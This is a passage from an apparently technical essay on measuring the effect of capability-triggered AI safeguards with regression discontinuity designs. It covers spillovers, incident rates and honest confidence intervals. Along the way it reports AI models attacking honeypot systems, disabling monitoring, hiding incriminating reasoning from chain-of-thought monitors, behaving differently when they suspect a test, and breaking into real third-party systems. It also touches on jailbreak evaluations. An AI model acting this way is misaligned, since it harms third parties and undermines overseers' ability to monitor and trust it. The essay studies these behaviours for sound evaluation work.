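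The choice of outcome matters because restricting access to a model can reduce the number of successful misuses while raising the success rate per attempt. Suppose 80 novices and 20 experts each try once to misuse a hypothetical model in a month, and novices succeed 10 per cent of the time and experts 60 per cent. They succeed 8 + 12 = 20 times, or in 20 per cent of attempts. The developer then restricts access and keeps out 70 of the novices and 5 of the experts. The remaining 10 novices and 15 experts succeed 1 + 9 = 10 times in 25 attempts, or 40 per cent.

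The 24-model data set avoids this problem because every model faces the same fixed set of misuse attempts. That also means it cannot be used to measure any benefit from keeping attackers out. To include that benefit, a researcher has to look at incidents in real use.

RD also assumes that safeguards on one model do not affect other models' outcomes. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, or a spillover. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 cause spillovers by design. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they send queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but those are the sessions where misuse is most likely. If a researcher used Opus 4.8 as the comparison model, its record would include risky queries that Fable's safeguards had sent to it.

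Attackers can also switch models on their own. Suppose a model that solves 13 tasks and one that solves 14 would each have 20 incidents a month without safeguards. Safeguards on the second model prevent 10 of its incidents, but 6 of the blocked attackers switch to the first model and succeed there. The second model now has 10 incidents and the first has 26, an apparent reduction of 16. But the safeguards reduced incidents on the second model by 10, and the total across both models by only 4, from 40 to 36.

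A spillover can also hide an effect. If the developer runs its new classifiers on both models and each model's incidents fall to 10, the comparison shows no difference, even though the classifiers have prevented 20 incidents.

### Astra and Sol under test

OpenAI has published a detailed comparison of Astra with Sol. Three of the tests bear closely on the safeguards.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Conditions |
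|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing disallowed cyber requests under jailbreak attack | 59% refused | 91.5% refused | Model alone, without production safeguards |
| Attacking a "honeypot" instead of solving the assigned task | 56% of runs | No runs | Very hard hacking tasks, without active cyber safeguards |
| Higher-severity misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 73 flags | 34 flags | 54,218 past tasks from inside OpenAI, with simulated tools |

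The refusal figures exaggerate the gap that ordinary users would see, because OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests used prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI expected the older models to do badly on them. In an extreme case, two equally robust models would each fail on a random fifth of all prompts, and their failures would be unrelated. On a test built only from prompts the older model had failed on, the older model would score zero and the newer one 80 per cent. Astra might also have merely learned to resist familiar attacks, so OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

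For the honeypot test, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Stealing that copy was easier than solving the problem. According to Astra's system card, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 per cent of the problems legitimately. OpenAI gave 56 per cent for Sol in its announcement of 1 September but 48 per cent in its launch post, for a test it describes in similar terms, so the size of the gap between the models may depend on the set-up. OpenAI developed the test after the Hugging Face incident, which grew out of the same kind of problem. It says it did not train Astra on honeypots, although Astra's training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions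 in general.

The coding comparison is the closest of the three to normal use. OpenAI took tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both models write it, so they faced identical work. It then flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra had 34 flags, 53 per cent fewer than Sol's 73. The difference is too large to put down to chance, though both rates are tiny, at 0.063 per cent of tasks for Astra and 0.135 per cent for Sol.

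A monitor found these cases by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. This could explain the entire fall only if the monitor's detection rate for Astra's misbehaviour was less than half its rate for Sol's, since 34/73 is about 0.47. Such a large difference seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall.

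None of the three results isolates the effect of the Critical safeguards. OpenAI ran the first two tests without its production safeguards, and the third scored the model's own conduct. Classifiers that block requests, monitors that stop tasks and restricted access therefore had little or no chance to affect the results. The safeguards could still have affected them through training, but Astra's training differed from Sol's in many ways, including the composition of the data and the grading of answers. OpenAI calls Astra's alignment the culmination of several long-running projects, which would presumably have continued whatever Astra scored on a cyber test.

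Astra is also more capable. If $x$ is a capability score, $\beta$ the change in the outcome for each additional point of it, and $u$ the effect of all the other differences between the two models, then

$$Y_{\text{Astra}} - Y_{\text{Sol}} = \tau + \beta\,(x_{\text{Astra}} - x_{\text{Sol}}) + u.$$

Even if both scores are available, the left side of the equation is one number and the right side has three unknowns. With several models on each side of the cutoff, a researcher could estimate $\beta$ from the slopes and hope that $u$ averages out, but with only one model on each side, there are no slopes to estimate and nothing to average.

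### Models that suspect a test

Test results are useful as outcomes only if models behave in tests roughly as they do in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test. This is only one model and one test, and a model that considers the possibility might not act on it. But researchers can no longer assume that the model will mistake the test for real work.

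Suspicion does most damage to RD if the safeguards themselves change it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs when it believes the situation is real and in 5 per cent when it suspects a test. Below the cutoff, models suspect a test in 10 per cent of runs, so their measured rate is

$$0.10 \times 5 + 0.90 \times 20 = 18.5 \text{ per cent}.$$

Suppose that the extra safety training makes models above the cutoff more alert to tests, so that they suspect a test in 50 per cent of runs. Their measured rate is $0.50 \times 5 + 0.50 \times 20 = 12.5$ per cent. The estimated effect is a reduction of 6 points, although behaviour in real use hasn't changed. If suspicion instead rose steadily with capability, with no break at the cutoff, RD would still correctly estimate the effect on behaviour under test, but that estimate might not hold for behaviour in real use.

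OpenAI checked for this in its coding comparison. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, against 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original staff traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer higher-severity flags than Sol. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but it relies on models writing down their suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

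A model that suspects it is being tested may also seem more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the challenge, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. This happened in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the test overstates the danger. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results.

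Both the direction and the size of the bias are uncertain. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that also tested Astra, found that the model stated awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at a higher one. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. The most useful missing number is how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Anthropic reported signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed.

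### Incidents and units of use

Incidents in real use sidestep much of this problem, and they can reflect every part of the bundle. They need a denominator, however. If one model has 30 incidents in 10 million sessions and another has 12 in 2 million, the second has fewer incidents but twice the rate, 6 per million against 3. The outcome for model $i$ should therefore be

$$Y_i = \frac{I_i}{E_i},$$

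where $I_i$ is the number of incidents and $E_i$ is the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which an incident could have happened.

The definition of exposure can greatly change the rate. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real third-party systems during cyber evaluations. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or records of model runs, in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, found in transcripts the first scan had missed, and a later search of about 481 million more broadly chosen transcripts that found no others of similar severity. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about 21 per million. Four in 481 million is less than 0.01 per million, some 2,500 times lower, for nearly the same events. The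 broader search included many runs without internet access, so the lower rate is a poor guide to how Claude behaves when it has access.

When AISI's own testing went wrong that month, it was clearer how many runs the incidents came from. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, or 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, so this rate can't be used as the incident rate under production safeguards.

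Public incident databases list harms involving deployed models but don't count the sessions without harm, so researchers can't calculate a rate of harm from them alone. The AI Incident Database collects reports, largely from the press, of harm or near harm involving AI systems. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds events automatically in news coverage. Both are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur. But journalists write about striking cases and often don't name the exact model version, which a researcher needs to place an incident above or below a cutoff.

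Legal reporting duties could improve the incident counts used as numerators. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of frontier models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

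These duties depend mainly on a model's training compute or its developer's revenue, so they should not begin at a capability cutoff and create a separate jump there. But their definitions are narrow. California's covers events such as deaths or injuries from the loss of control of a model, and leaves out most ordinary misuse. California's law also exempts individual reports from public-records requests and requires the state to publish anonymised summaries. An outside researcher couldn't match those summaries to capability scores, but a regulator with access to the reports might be able to match the incidents to scores.

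### How better monitoring can raise the count

Developers can report only the incidents they detect, and the treatment includes monitoring, which is meant to detect more of them. Suppose a model would have 100 true incidents a year without the stronger safeguards, and the developer would detect and record 20 per cent of them, or 20. If the safeguards halve true incidents to 50 but raise the detection rate to 60 per cent, the developer records 30. Recorded incidents rise by half although true incidents fall by half, because the detection rate triples.

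Let $N_0$ and $N_1$ be the true numbers of incidents without and with the safeguards, and $d_0$ and $d_1$ the detected shares. With equal exposure, the ratio of recorded incidents is

$$\frac{N_1 d_1}{N_0 d_0} = \frac{50}{100} \times \frac{0.60}{0.20} = 0.5 \times 3 = 1.5.$$

When the detection rate triples, recorded incidents fall only if the safeguards prevent more than two thirds of actual incidents. RD can't remove this bias because detection jumps at the same cutoff as the safeguards. More data would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce the bias.

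The most direct remedy is to search the records of both groups of models afterwards with the same detector. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that a developer can do this at a very large scale, but its first scan missed a case, so no search can be assumed complete. The detector must also miss the same share of incidents in both groups, which is doubtful if more capable models hide their actions better.

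Alternatively, a developer can estimate the detected shares and divide the observed counts by them, which in the example recovers the true counts of 100 (20/0.20) and 50 (30/0.60). AISI did part of this for a monitor that detects cheating in its evaluations. It ran the monitor on cases that people had already identified to see how many it missed, and it still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Incidents discovered in other ways provide a further check. AISI's security team discovered the July incident after noticing unusual data transfers, and a victim may report an attack whether or not the developer's classifiers caught it.

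Without such information, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If recorded incidents rise by half and a researcher knows only that detection improved by a factor between 1 and 5, the true change could be anything from a 50 per cent increase to a 70 per cent reduction.

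## What a score with few values leaves unknown

The RD formula uses average outcomes at scores closer and closer to the cutoff, but scores on a 20-task test are 5 percentage points apart. If the cutoff is 14 tasks (70 per cent), the closest score below it is 13 (65 per cent). The distinct values that a score can take are called its support points, and the hypothetical data set has six, three on each side of the cutoff.

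The score can equal the cutoff of 14 tasks, so the treated average there is observed, at 18 per cent. Only the untreated average there is missing. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2024) discusses a score with the same six values. No untreated case can be closer than one step below the cutoff, so a researcher who wants the effect at the cutoff has to extrapolate, however large the sample.

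This is less of a problem when the steps between scores are small. Cattaneo and colleagues also analyse 40,582 students at a Canadian university that put students on probation when their grade average fell below a cutoff. The averages move in steps of 0.01 and take 429 distinct values. Standard RD methods treat each distinct value roughly as one observation. Consistent with this, the estimated effect of probation on the next term's grades is similar whether it comes from all the students (a rise of 0.224 points) or from the 429 averages alone (0.246). By this count, the hypothetical data set has six observations instead of 24, and it would still have six with a hundred models at each score.

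### Any effect fits an unrestricted curve

Continuity means that the untreated curve has no break at 14 tasks, but it doesn't limit how far the curve can move between 13 and 14. The curve could be at 26 per cent at 13 and take any value at 14. Kolesár and Rothe (2017) point out in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable* that any effect then fits the data, even in a very large sample. In the example, the only limit is that a percentage has to be between 0 and 100, so the effect could be anything from a fall of 82 points to a rise of 18.

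A fairly mild assumption puts a lower limit on the safeguards' benefit. Suppose that, without the safeguards, misuse never becomes less successful as models become more capable. The untreated average at 14 tasks would then be at least 26 per cent, the average at 13 tasks. The safeguards would therefore lower misuse by at least 8 points, which is the simple difference between 13 and 14 tasks. The assumption could fail if more capable models also had better general safety training, and it sets no upper limit on the benefit.

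### What a limit on curvature adds

Kolesár and Rothe limit how sharply the curve can bend. Let $f(x)$ be the average outcome without safeguards at score $x$. They assume that the second derivative of $f$, the rate at which its slope changes, stays between $-K$ and $K$. The slope then changes by at most $K$ between scores that are one task apart.

Now compare the step from 12 to 13 tasks with the step from 13 to 14. Each point on the earlier step has a partner exactly one task further along, where the slope differs by at most $K$. The average slopes over the two steps therefore also differ by at most $K$. Over a step of one task, the average slope is just the change in $f$, so

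$$\bigl|\,[f(0) - f(-1)] - [f(-1) - f(-2)]\,\bigr| \le K,$$

which rearranges to

$$2f(-1) - f(-2) - K \;\le\; f(0) \;\le\; 2f(-1) - f(-2) + K.$$

Misuse rises by 3 points between 12 and 13 tasks. If $K = 2$, misuse without safeguards would rise by a further 1 to 5 points between 13 and 14 tasks, to an average of 27 to 31 per cent. The average at 14 tasks with safeguards is 18 per cent, so the effect is between −13 and −9 points.

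| $K$ | Misuse at 14 tasks without safeguards (%) | Possible effects of the safeguards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | −11 |
| 1 | 28 to 30 | −12 to −10 |
| 2 | 27 to 31 | −13 to −9 |
| 5 | 24 to 34 | −16 to −6 |
| 11 | 18 to 40 | −22 to 0 |

With $K = 0$, the curve is a straight line and the estimate is −11, as before. The safeguards reduce misuse for every $K$ below 11. The curve could account for the whole effect only if it went from rising by 3 points per task to falling by 8 in a single step.

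These ranges treat the averages as exactly known, as if the developer had tested an unlimited number of models at each score. With only 24 models, a confidence interval must be wider to allow for chance. More models would remove that extra width, but with $K = 2$ the range from −13 to −9 would remain. Statisticians call such an effect partially identified. No estimator can converge on its true value, but Noack and Rothe (2019) stress in *Bias-Aware Inference in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs* that inference is still worthwhile. A developer deciding whether to keep the safeguards may not care whether they prevent 9 points of misuse or 13.

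A fuzzy design also requires extrapolating the share of models with safeguards. The earlier fuzzy estimate was −11/0.60 ≈ −18.3 points. If curvature leaves the fall in misuse uncertain by 2 points and the jump in the share by 0.10 in either direction, the effect could be anything from −13/0.50 = −26 to −9/0.70 ≈ −12.9 points. If the jump in the share could be zero or slightly negative, the possible effects split into two ranges, one of large reductions and one of large increases.

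### Why more scores on the same line don't help

The models with 11 tasks don't narrow the range, even though the three lower averages of 20, 23 and 26 lie on a straight line. A curve can pass through all three and still reach 31 at 14 tasks if it bends downward as sharply as $K$ allows between 11 and 12 tasks, then upward equally sharply from 12 to 14. With $K = 2$, this curve stays within a quarter of a point of the straight line between 11 and 13 tasks. That agrees with Kolesár and Rothe's rule that the curve can differ from a straight line by at most $K/8$ between two scores one unit apart. Averages at 10 and 9 tasks on the same line wouldn't help either, because the curve could pass through them too by continuing to alternate between downward and upward bends.

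A bend in the averages would be more informative. Suppose the models with 11 tasks averaged 22 per cent instead of 20. Misuse would then rise by 1 point on the first step and 3 on the second, which is the largest change in slope that $K = 2$ allows. The curve would have to bend upward at the maximum rate from 11 to 13 tasks, so its slope at 13 would be exactly 4. The untreated average at 14 tasks would then be between 29 and 31, and the range of effects would shrink by half, to between −13 and −11.

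That bend would also rule out any $K$ below 2. But the data can't show that a proposed $K$ is large enough, because the curve might bend more sharply where there are no scores. A researcher therefore has to justify $K$ partly from outside the data.

Some newer methods estimate a smoothness bound instead. *PLRD* (Ghosh, Imbens and Wager, 2025) fits a cubic curve to estimate how quickly the second derivative changes, which is a different bound from $K$, and normally assumes that the treatment effect varies linearly with the score. In large samples, the fit is guaranteed to find the right bound if the score is continuous, but there is no such guarantee for discrete scores. The method still gives valid intervals for discrete scores if the researcher supplies a suitable bound. In simulations modelled on five published data sets with discrete scores, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true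 effect 95.9 to 97.6 per cent of the time. That is encouraging, but six support points are very few. A cubic fitted to the six averages in the example would find no curvature, because the averages on each side lie on a straight line. The method would then put the effect very close to −11 merely because three points happened to line up.

### Scores that are counts

A count of solved tasks takes only whole values, so the curve between 13 and 14 doesn't describe any real models. Noack and Rothe interpret the assumption to mean that some sufficiently smooth curve passes through the true averages at the scores that do occur. In the example, $K$ then limits how much the change in the average from 13 to 14 tasks can differ from the change from 12 to 13. This is reasonable if each additional task represents about the same gain in capability. If the tasks that separate the best models are much harder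 than the rest, $K$ should be larger.

When a score has very few values, Cattaneo and colleagues suggest local randomization as an alternative. It treats cases just above and just below the cutoff as if they had been assigned at random, and it can work with only two scores. The effect then applies to models that score 13 or 14 tasks, not only to those at the cutoff. In the probation data, the method gave an effect of 0.234 grade points, close to the other estimates, probably because a difference of 0.01 of a grade point is trivial. A difference of one task in 20 is larger and matters more, and in the hypothetical data the method would give the same −8 points as the simple comparison, which ignores the upward trend in misuse. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) gives a different justification for comparing cases near the cutoff, based on chance variation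 in the score.

### Scores that someone has rounded

Suppose the developer runs each task ten times and gives partial credit for the share of runs that succeed. A model can now score 13.7, but the safeguards still begin at 14. If the developer publishes only whole numbers, outside researchers cannot see the exact score. This problem is common. In *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?*, Dong and Kolesár (2023) surveyed RD papers in seven leading economics journals and found that 23 per cent used a running variable measured with error, mostly because of rounding or grouping.

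If the developer rounds scores down, a score of 13.7 is recorded as 13, and every model recorded at 14 has the safeguards. Dong and Kolesár show that researchers can then use the recorded score as the running variable, provided average outcomes vary smoothly with it. The estimated effect applies to all models recorded at 14, whose true scores range from 14 to just under 15.

If the developer rounds to the nearest whole number, 13.7 becomes 14, and the models recorded at 14 include some with safeguards and some without. Researchers have to drop all of them and extrapolate to 14 from the scores on either side. With $K = 2$ and the other averages unchanged, the average at 14 tasks would be 27 to 31 per cent without safeguards and 16 to 20 per cent with them. The effect would be between −15 and −7 percentage points, a range twice as wide as before.

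Dong and Kolesár measured how rounding affects an estimate, using data on 186,575 people in Florida, where some people too young to vote in 2008 could preregister for later elections. They estimated how eligibility to preregister affected turnout in 2012, first from exact birth dates and then from birth months alone. With a cautious rule for the smoothness bound, which limits how much curvature is allowed, the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points using dates and from −8.5 to 15.9 using months. With a less cautious rule, it ran from 1.3 to 4.4 using dates and from 0.9 to 5.9 using months. Rounding can therefore make the interval too wide to detect an effect even in a very large sample, depending on how much curvature the researcher allows.

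Other methods for estimating the effect at the exact cutoff from rounded scores need extra data or assumptions about how the true scores are distributed. It would be much easier for the developer to release the unrounded scores.

### Tiers with an order but no distance

When the scores are tiers such as High and Critical, any extrapolation depends on how we number them. Suppose misuse without safeguards averages 23 per cent in the lowest tier and 26 per cent in the next. If we number the tiers 1, 2 and 3, a straight line predicts 29 per cent in the third. If we number them 1, 2 and 4, it predicts 32 per cent. Both numberings keep the tiers in order, so we can't tell from the data which prediction is right. A bound on curvature is also meaningless here, because curvature depends on the distances between tiers.

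Credit ratings have the same problem. In March 2016 the European Central Bank announced that it would buy corporate bonds, but only those rated BBB− or better. *A Regression Discontinuity Design for Ordinal Running Variables* (Li, Mercatanti and colleagues, 2019) examines whether eligibility made borrowing cheaper. Simply comparing bonds rated BBB− with bonds one notch lower, at BB+, was unsatisfactory because the two groups differed markedly in other ways.

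They therefore built a continuous score by estimating the probability that each bond would be rated BBB− or better from features of the bond and its issuer, such as maturity, profitability and debt. They kept only bonds in a middle range of this score, where eligible and ineligible bonds had similar features after weighting. This replaces the curvature bound with the assumption that eligibility is as good as random among bonds with the same measured features. Eligible bonds had spreads 17 to 22 basis points lower, or about a fifth of a percentage point.

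A check on bonds issued before the programme is less reassuring than Li and colleagues suggest. The programme could not have affected those bonds, yet the same method gave spread reductions of 29 and 31 basis points. Neither estimate differed significantly from zero, but both were larger than the main result, so bonds rated BBB− or better may already have had lower spreads for other reasons.

In principle, a researcher could treat AI tiers the same way, predicting each model's tier from its training compute and public benchmark scores. But the bond comparisons used only 30 to 43 of the 591 bonds with complete data. At that rate, a comparison could use only one or two of 24 models.

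### When a longer test helps

A developer could narrow the gap below the cutoff by adding tasks. If the two nearest scores below it are $g$ and $2g$ away, measured in original tasks, then by the earlier argument the untreated average is uncertain by $Kg^2$ in each direction instead of $K$. Suppose the test grows to 100 tasks of similar difficulty, with a cutoff of 70. Each new task is worth a fifth of an original one, so $g = 0.2$, and with $K = 2$ the uncertainty falls from 2 points to $2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.08$. Chance would then be the main source of uncertainty, because 24 models spread over the 30 scores from 55 to 84 would average less than one per score.

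This gain depends on the developer using the longer test to decide on the safeguards. Suppose the developer still decides using the original 20 tasks and runs the other 80 only for information. A model that solves 13 of the 20 and 72 of the 100 gets no safeguards, while one that solves 14 and 67 gets them, so reaching 70 on the long test has no effect on the decision. The nearest untreated models are still a whole task below the real cutoff of 14. The extra tasks could at most help a researcher check whether models that solve 13 and 14 are otherwise similar.

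Rounding scores to apply the rule would do no harm as long as researchers had the unrounded scores. If the developer rounded the 100-task score to the nearest 5 before comparing it with 70, the safeguards would begin at 68, and a researcher could use 68 as the cutoff.

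## Choosing a bandwidth and computing an honest confidence interval

A limit on curvature gives a range of possible effects, but that range doesn't account for chance. With only four models per score, chance can move each average by several points. Suppose the misuse rates of models with the same score have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The average for four such models then has a standard error of $6/\sqrt{4} = 3$ points. A confidence interval for the effect has to allow for both this variation and curvature.

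### Local linear regression

Most RD studies use local linear regression. The researcher chooses a bandwidth $h$ and drops every case further than $h$ from the cutoff. She then fits one straight line to the remaining cases below the cutoff and another to those above, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. Some versions give more weight to cases near the cutoff. With a bandwidth of three tasks and equal weights, this calculation gave −11 for the 24 models.

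Each fitted value at the cutoff is a weighted sum of the averages, with weights that depend only on the scores. In the example,

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}(20) + \tfrac{1}{3}(23) + \tfrac{4}{3}(26) = 29 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{5}{6}(18) + \tfrac{1}{3}(20) - \tfrac{1}{6}(22) = 18.$$

The weight on 11 tasks is negative because a higher average there would make the lower line flatter, which would lower its prediction at 14. The standard error of the estimated effect follows from the squares of the six weights:

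$$3\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{16}{9} + \tfrac{25}{36} + \tfrac{4}{36} + \tfrac{1}{36}} \approx 5.34.$$

Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the lower line, because it has to reach a score at which it has no data.

The conventional 95 per cent interval is $-11 \pm 1.96 \times 5.34$, or −21.5 to −0.5. It excludes zero, so a researcher would normally report that the safeguards reduce misuse. But if the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation of 6 from the 24 models, the correct multiplier is 2.10 instead of 1.96, and the interval becomes −22.2 to 0.2, which includes zero. Both intervals also assume that the true curves are straight.

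### A window that cannot shrink

A wider window includes more cases, which lowers the standard error. But if the true relationship is curved, a straight line fits worse over a wider window, and the bias of the estimate grows roughly with $h^2$. The bandwidth that best balances bias and variance is proportional to $n^{-1/5}$, where $n$ is the sample size, so it halves when the sample becomes 32 times larger.

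Standard methods for continuous scores, such as undersmoothing and robust bias correction, rely on this shrinking. Undersmoothing uses a window somewhat narrower than the best one, so that the bias is negligible next to the standard error. Robust bias correction estimates the bias from the curvature in the data, subtracts it, and widens the interval to allow for error in that estimate.

Neither method works well when the score has few values. Fitting a line requires at least two scores, so in the example the window has to reach two tasks below the cutoff, however many models there are. If the developer had 32 times as many models, the rule would cut the window from 3 tasks to 1.5, leaving only the models with 13 tasks on the lower side. Imbens and Wager (2018) point out in *Optimized Regression Discontinuity Designs* that an automatic rule can even choose a window with no data. In Noack and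 Rothe's simulations with 15 scores on each side of the cutoff, the standard rule often chose a window too narrow for fitting the lines, so they had to set it by hand to include three scores on each side.

If a researcher keeps the window fixed and collects more models, the standard error shrinks towards zero but the bias stays the same, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

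### Clustering by score

Lee and Card (2006), in *Regression Discontinuity Inference with Specification Error*, proposed clustering the standard errors by score, which became common practice in economics after the paper's journal publication in 2008. They treat the gap between the true average at each score and the fitted line as a random draw shared by all cases with that score. This makes the errors of those cases correlated, so standard errors calculated as if the cases were independent are too small. Clustering takes one option in ordinary statistical software. Lee and Card expected it to widen most intervals, but warned that even clustered standard errors would be too small if the gap at the cutoff differed between treated and untreated cases.

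Kolesár and Rothe recommend against the practice. The true curve is fixed, so the gap at a given score is the same in every sample and biases the estimate in the same direction each time. Treating the gaps as independent draws also implies that neighbouring scores can have unrelated errors, which would make the curve jagged, but RD depends on a smooth curve.

They tested the practice on the wages of 170,693 employed American men aged 16 to 64, pretending that men received a treatment at age 40. Average wages change smoothly around that age, so the true effect is zero. They drew 10,000 random samples for each combination of sample size, window and type of curve, and counted how often a 95 per cent interval contained zero. The robust intervals in the table use standard errors that allow the spread of wages to differ by age but are not clustered.

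| Ages used | Curve on each side of 40 | Sample size | Clustered intervals containing zero | Robust intervals containing zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 45 | Straight line | 100 to 10,000 | 77–78% | 94–96% |
| 35 to 45 | Quadratic | 100 to 10,000 | 59–61% | 93–96% |
| 25 to 55 | Straight line | 10,000 | 35% | 15% |
| 16 to 64 | Straight line | 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Clustering made the intervals much too short in the narrow window, where the fitted curves are nearly right. In the wide windows, where wages curve too much for a straight line to fit well, clustering lengthened the intervals, but not nearly enough to cover the bias.

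Kolesár and Rothe trace these results to two opposing effects. A poor fit raises the clustered standard error, as Lee and Card intended. But with few distinct scores, even a fitted curve of the wrong shape passes close to the averages, which lowers the clustered standard error. The second effect is stronger for quadratics, because a more flexible curve can get closer to the averages.

The 24 models are an extreme case because their six averages lie exactly on the fitted lines. The residuals at each score therefore add up to zero, which makes the clustered standard error 0. The confidence interval would be the single number −11, even though models with the same score vary with a standard deviation of 6 points.

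Something close to this happened when Kolesár and Rothe reanalysed data that Oreopoulos had used to study how British workers' earnings changed after the minimum school-leaving age rose from 14 to 15 in 1947. They fitted two quadratics, one on each side of the change, to workers who turned 14 within three years of it, and estimated a rise in log earnings of 0.110, or about 12 per cent. The quadratics had six parameters between them, and there were only seven yearly averages to fit. The clustered interval ran from 0.102 to 0.119, whereas the ordinary robust one ran from −0.138 to 0.359.

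Corrections for small numbers of clusters solve only part of the problem. In the wage study, one such correction restored coverage when the fitted curve was nearly right, but some of its intervals were more than twice as long as the robust ones. Coverage generally stayed poor when the curve was clearly wrong.

Clustering is still appropriate when cases actually come in groups. For example, models from one developer may share training data and a safety team, which would justify clustering by developer. But only a few companies develop frontier models, so the standard error would again tend to be too small.

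### An interval that allows for curvature

Kolesár and Rothe instead propose keeping the estimate of −11 and widening the interval enough to cover the worst bias that $K$ allows. This interval is honest, meaning it keeps its stated coverage for every curve consistent with the assumptions.

The first step is to find the worst-case bias. The most misleading curves bend at the maximum rate throughout, so that they differ from a straight line by $Kx^2/2$. Applying the weights to these differences gives

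$$B = \frac{K}{2}\left|-\tfrac{2}{3}(9) + \tfrac{1}{3}(4) + \tfrac{4}{3}(1)\right| + \frac{K}{2}\left|\tfrac{1}{3}(1) - \tfrac{1}{6}(4)\right| = \frac{5K}{3} + \frac{K}{6} \approx 1.83K.$$

We add the two parts because the lower and upper curves can bend in opposite directions. With $K = 2$, the bias is at most 3.67 points.

Next, divide the worst-case bias by the standard error: $3.67/5.34 \approx 0.69$. The estimate could therefore be centred up to 0.69 standard errors away from the true effect. The usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes that it is centred on the true effect, so a larger one has to replace it. The right multiplier is the number $c$ for which a normal variable with mean 0.69 and standard deviation 1 falls between $-c$ and $c$ 95 per cent of the time. Here that is 2.34, and the interval is

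$$-11 \pm 2.34 \times 5.34, \quad\text{or } -23.5 \text{ to } 1.5.$$

Adding the full bias of 3.67 to the conventional margin would also be safe, but the interval would be longer than necessary because the bias cannot shift the estimate both up and down at once.

| $K$ | Worst-case bias (points) | Bias ÷ standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.96 | −21.5 to −0.5 |
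| 1 | 1.83 | 0.34 | 2.07 | −22.1 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 0.69 | 2.34 | −23.5 to 1.5 |
| 4 | 7.33 | 1.37 | 3.02 | −27.1 to 5.1 |

The method works for both discrete and continuous scores, and it does not require the window to shrink. However, the estimate must be roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful if a few cases dominate. *Honest inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, the guide to the RDHonest software, measures this by the largest share that any one case has in the sum of squared weights, and the software issues a warning when that share exceeds 0.1. In the example, each model that solves 13 tasks has a share of 0.14. If one of them had a misuse rate 12 points higher, the estimated effect would change from −11 to −15. The usual advice is to widen the window, but that would require including models that solve 10 tasks or fewer.

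Honest intervals are somewhat longer than necessary when the curves are straight. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026) reports an extra length of about 14 per cent in a simulation with a continuous score. In the example, the interval for $K = 2$ is 20 per cent longer than the conventional one. Ghosh and colleagues found a larger increase in simulations modelled on 12 published applications, where they used the software's automatic curvature bound. The honest intervals were typically 1.06 to 1.76 times as long as those from robust bias correction. They contained the true effect 96.8 to 99.0 per cent of the time, so their coverage was often higher than it had to be. Coverage for robust bias correction fell to 90.1 per cent in one application.

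### Why the conclusion reverses

The conventional interval excludes zero, but the honest interval includes zero when $K$ exceeds about 0.95. A researcher who calls the conventional result significant is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that the slope of the misuse curve changes by less than about one point from one task to the next.

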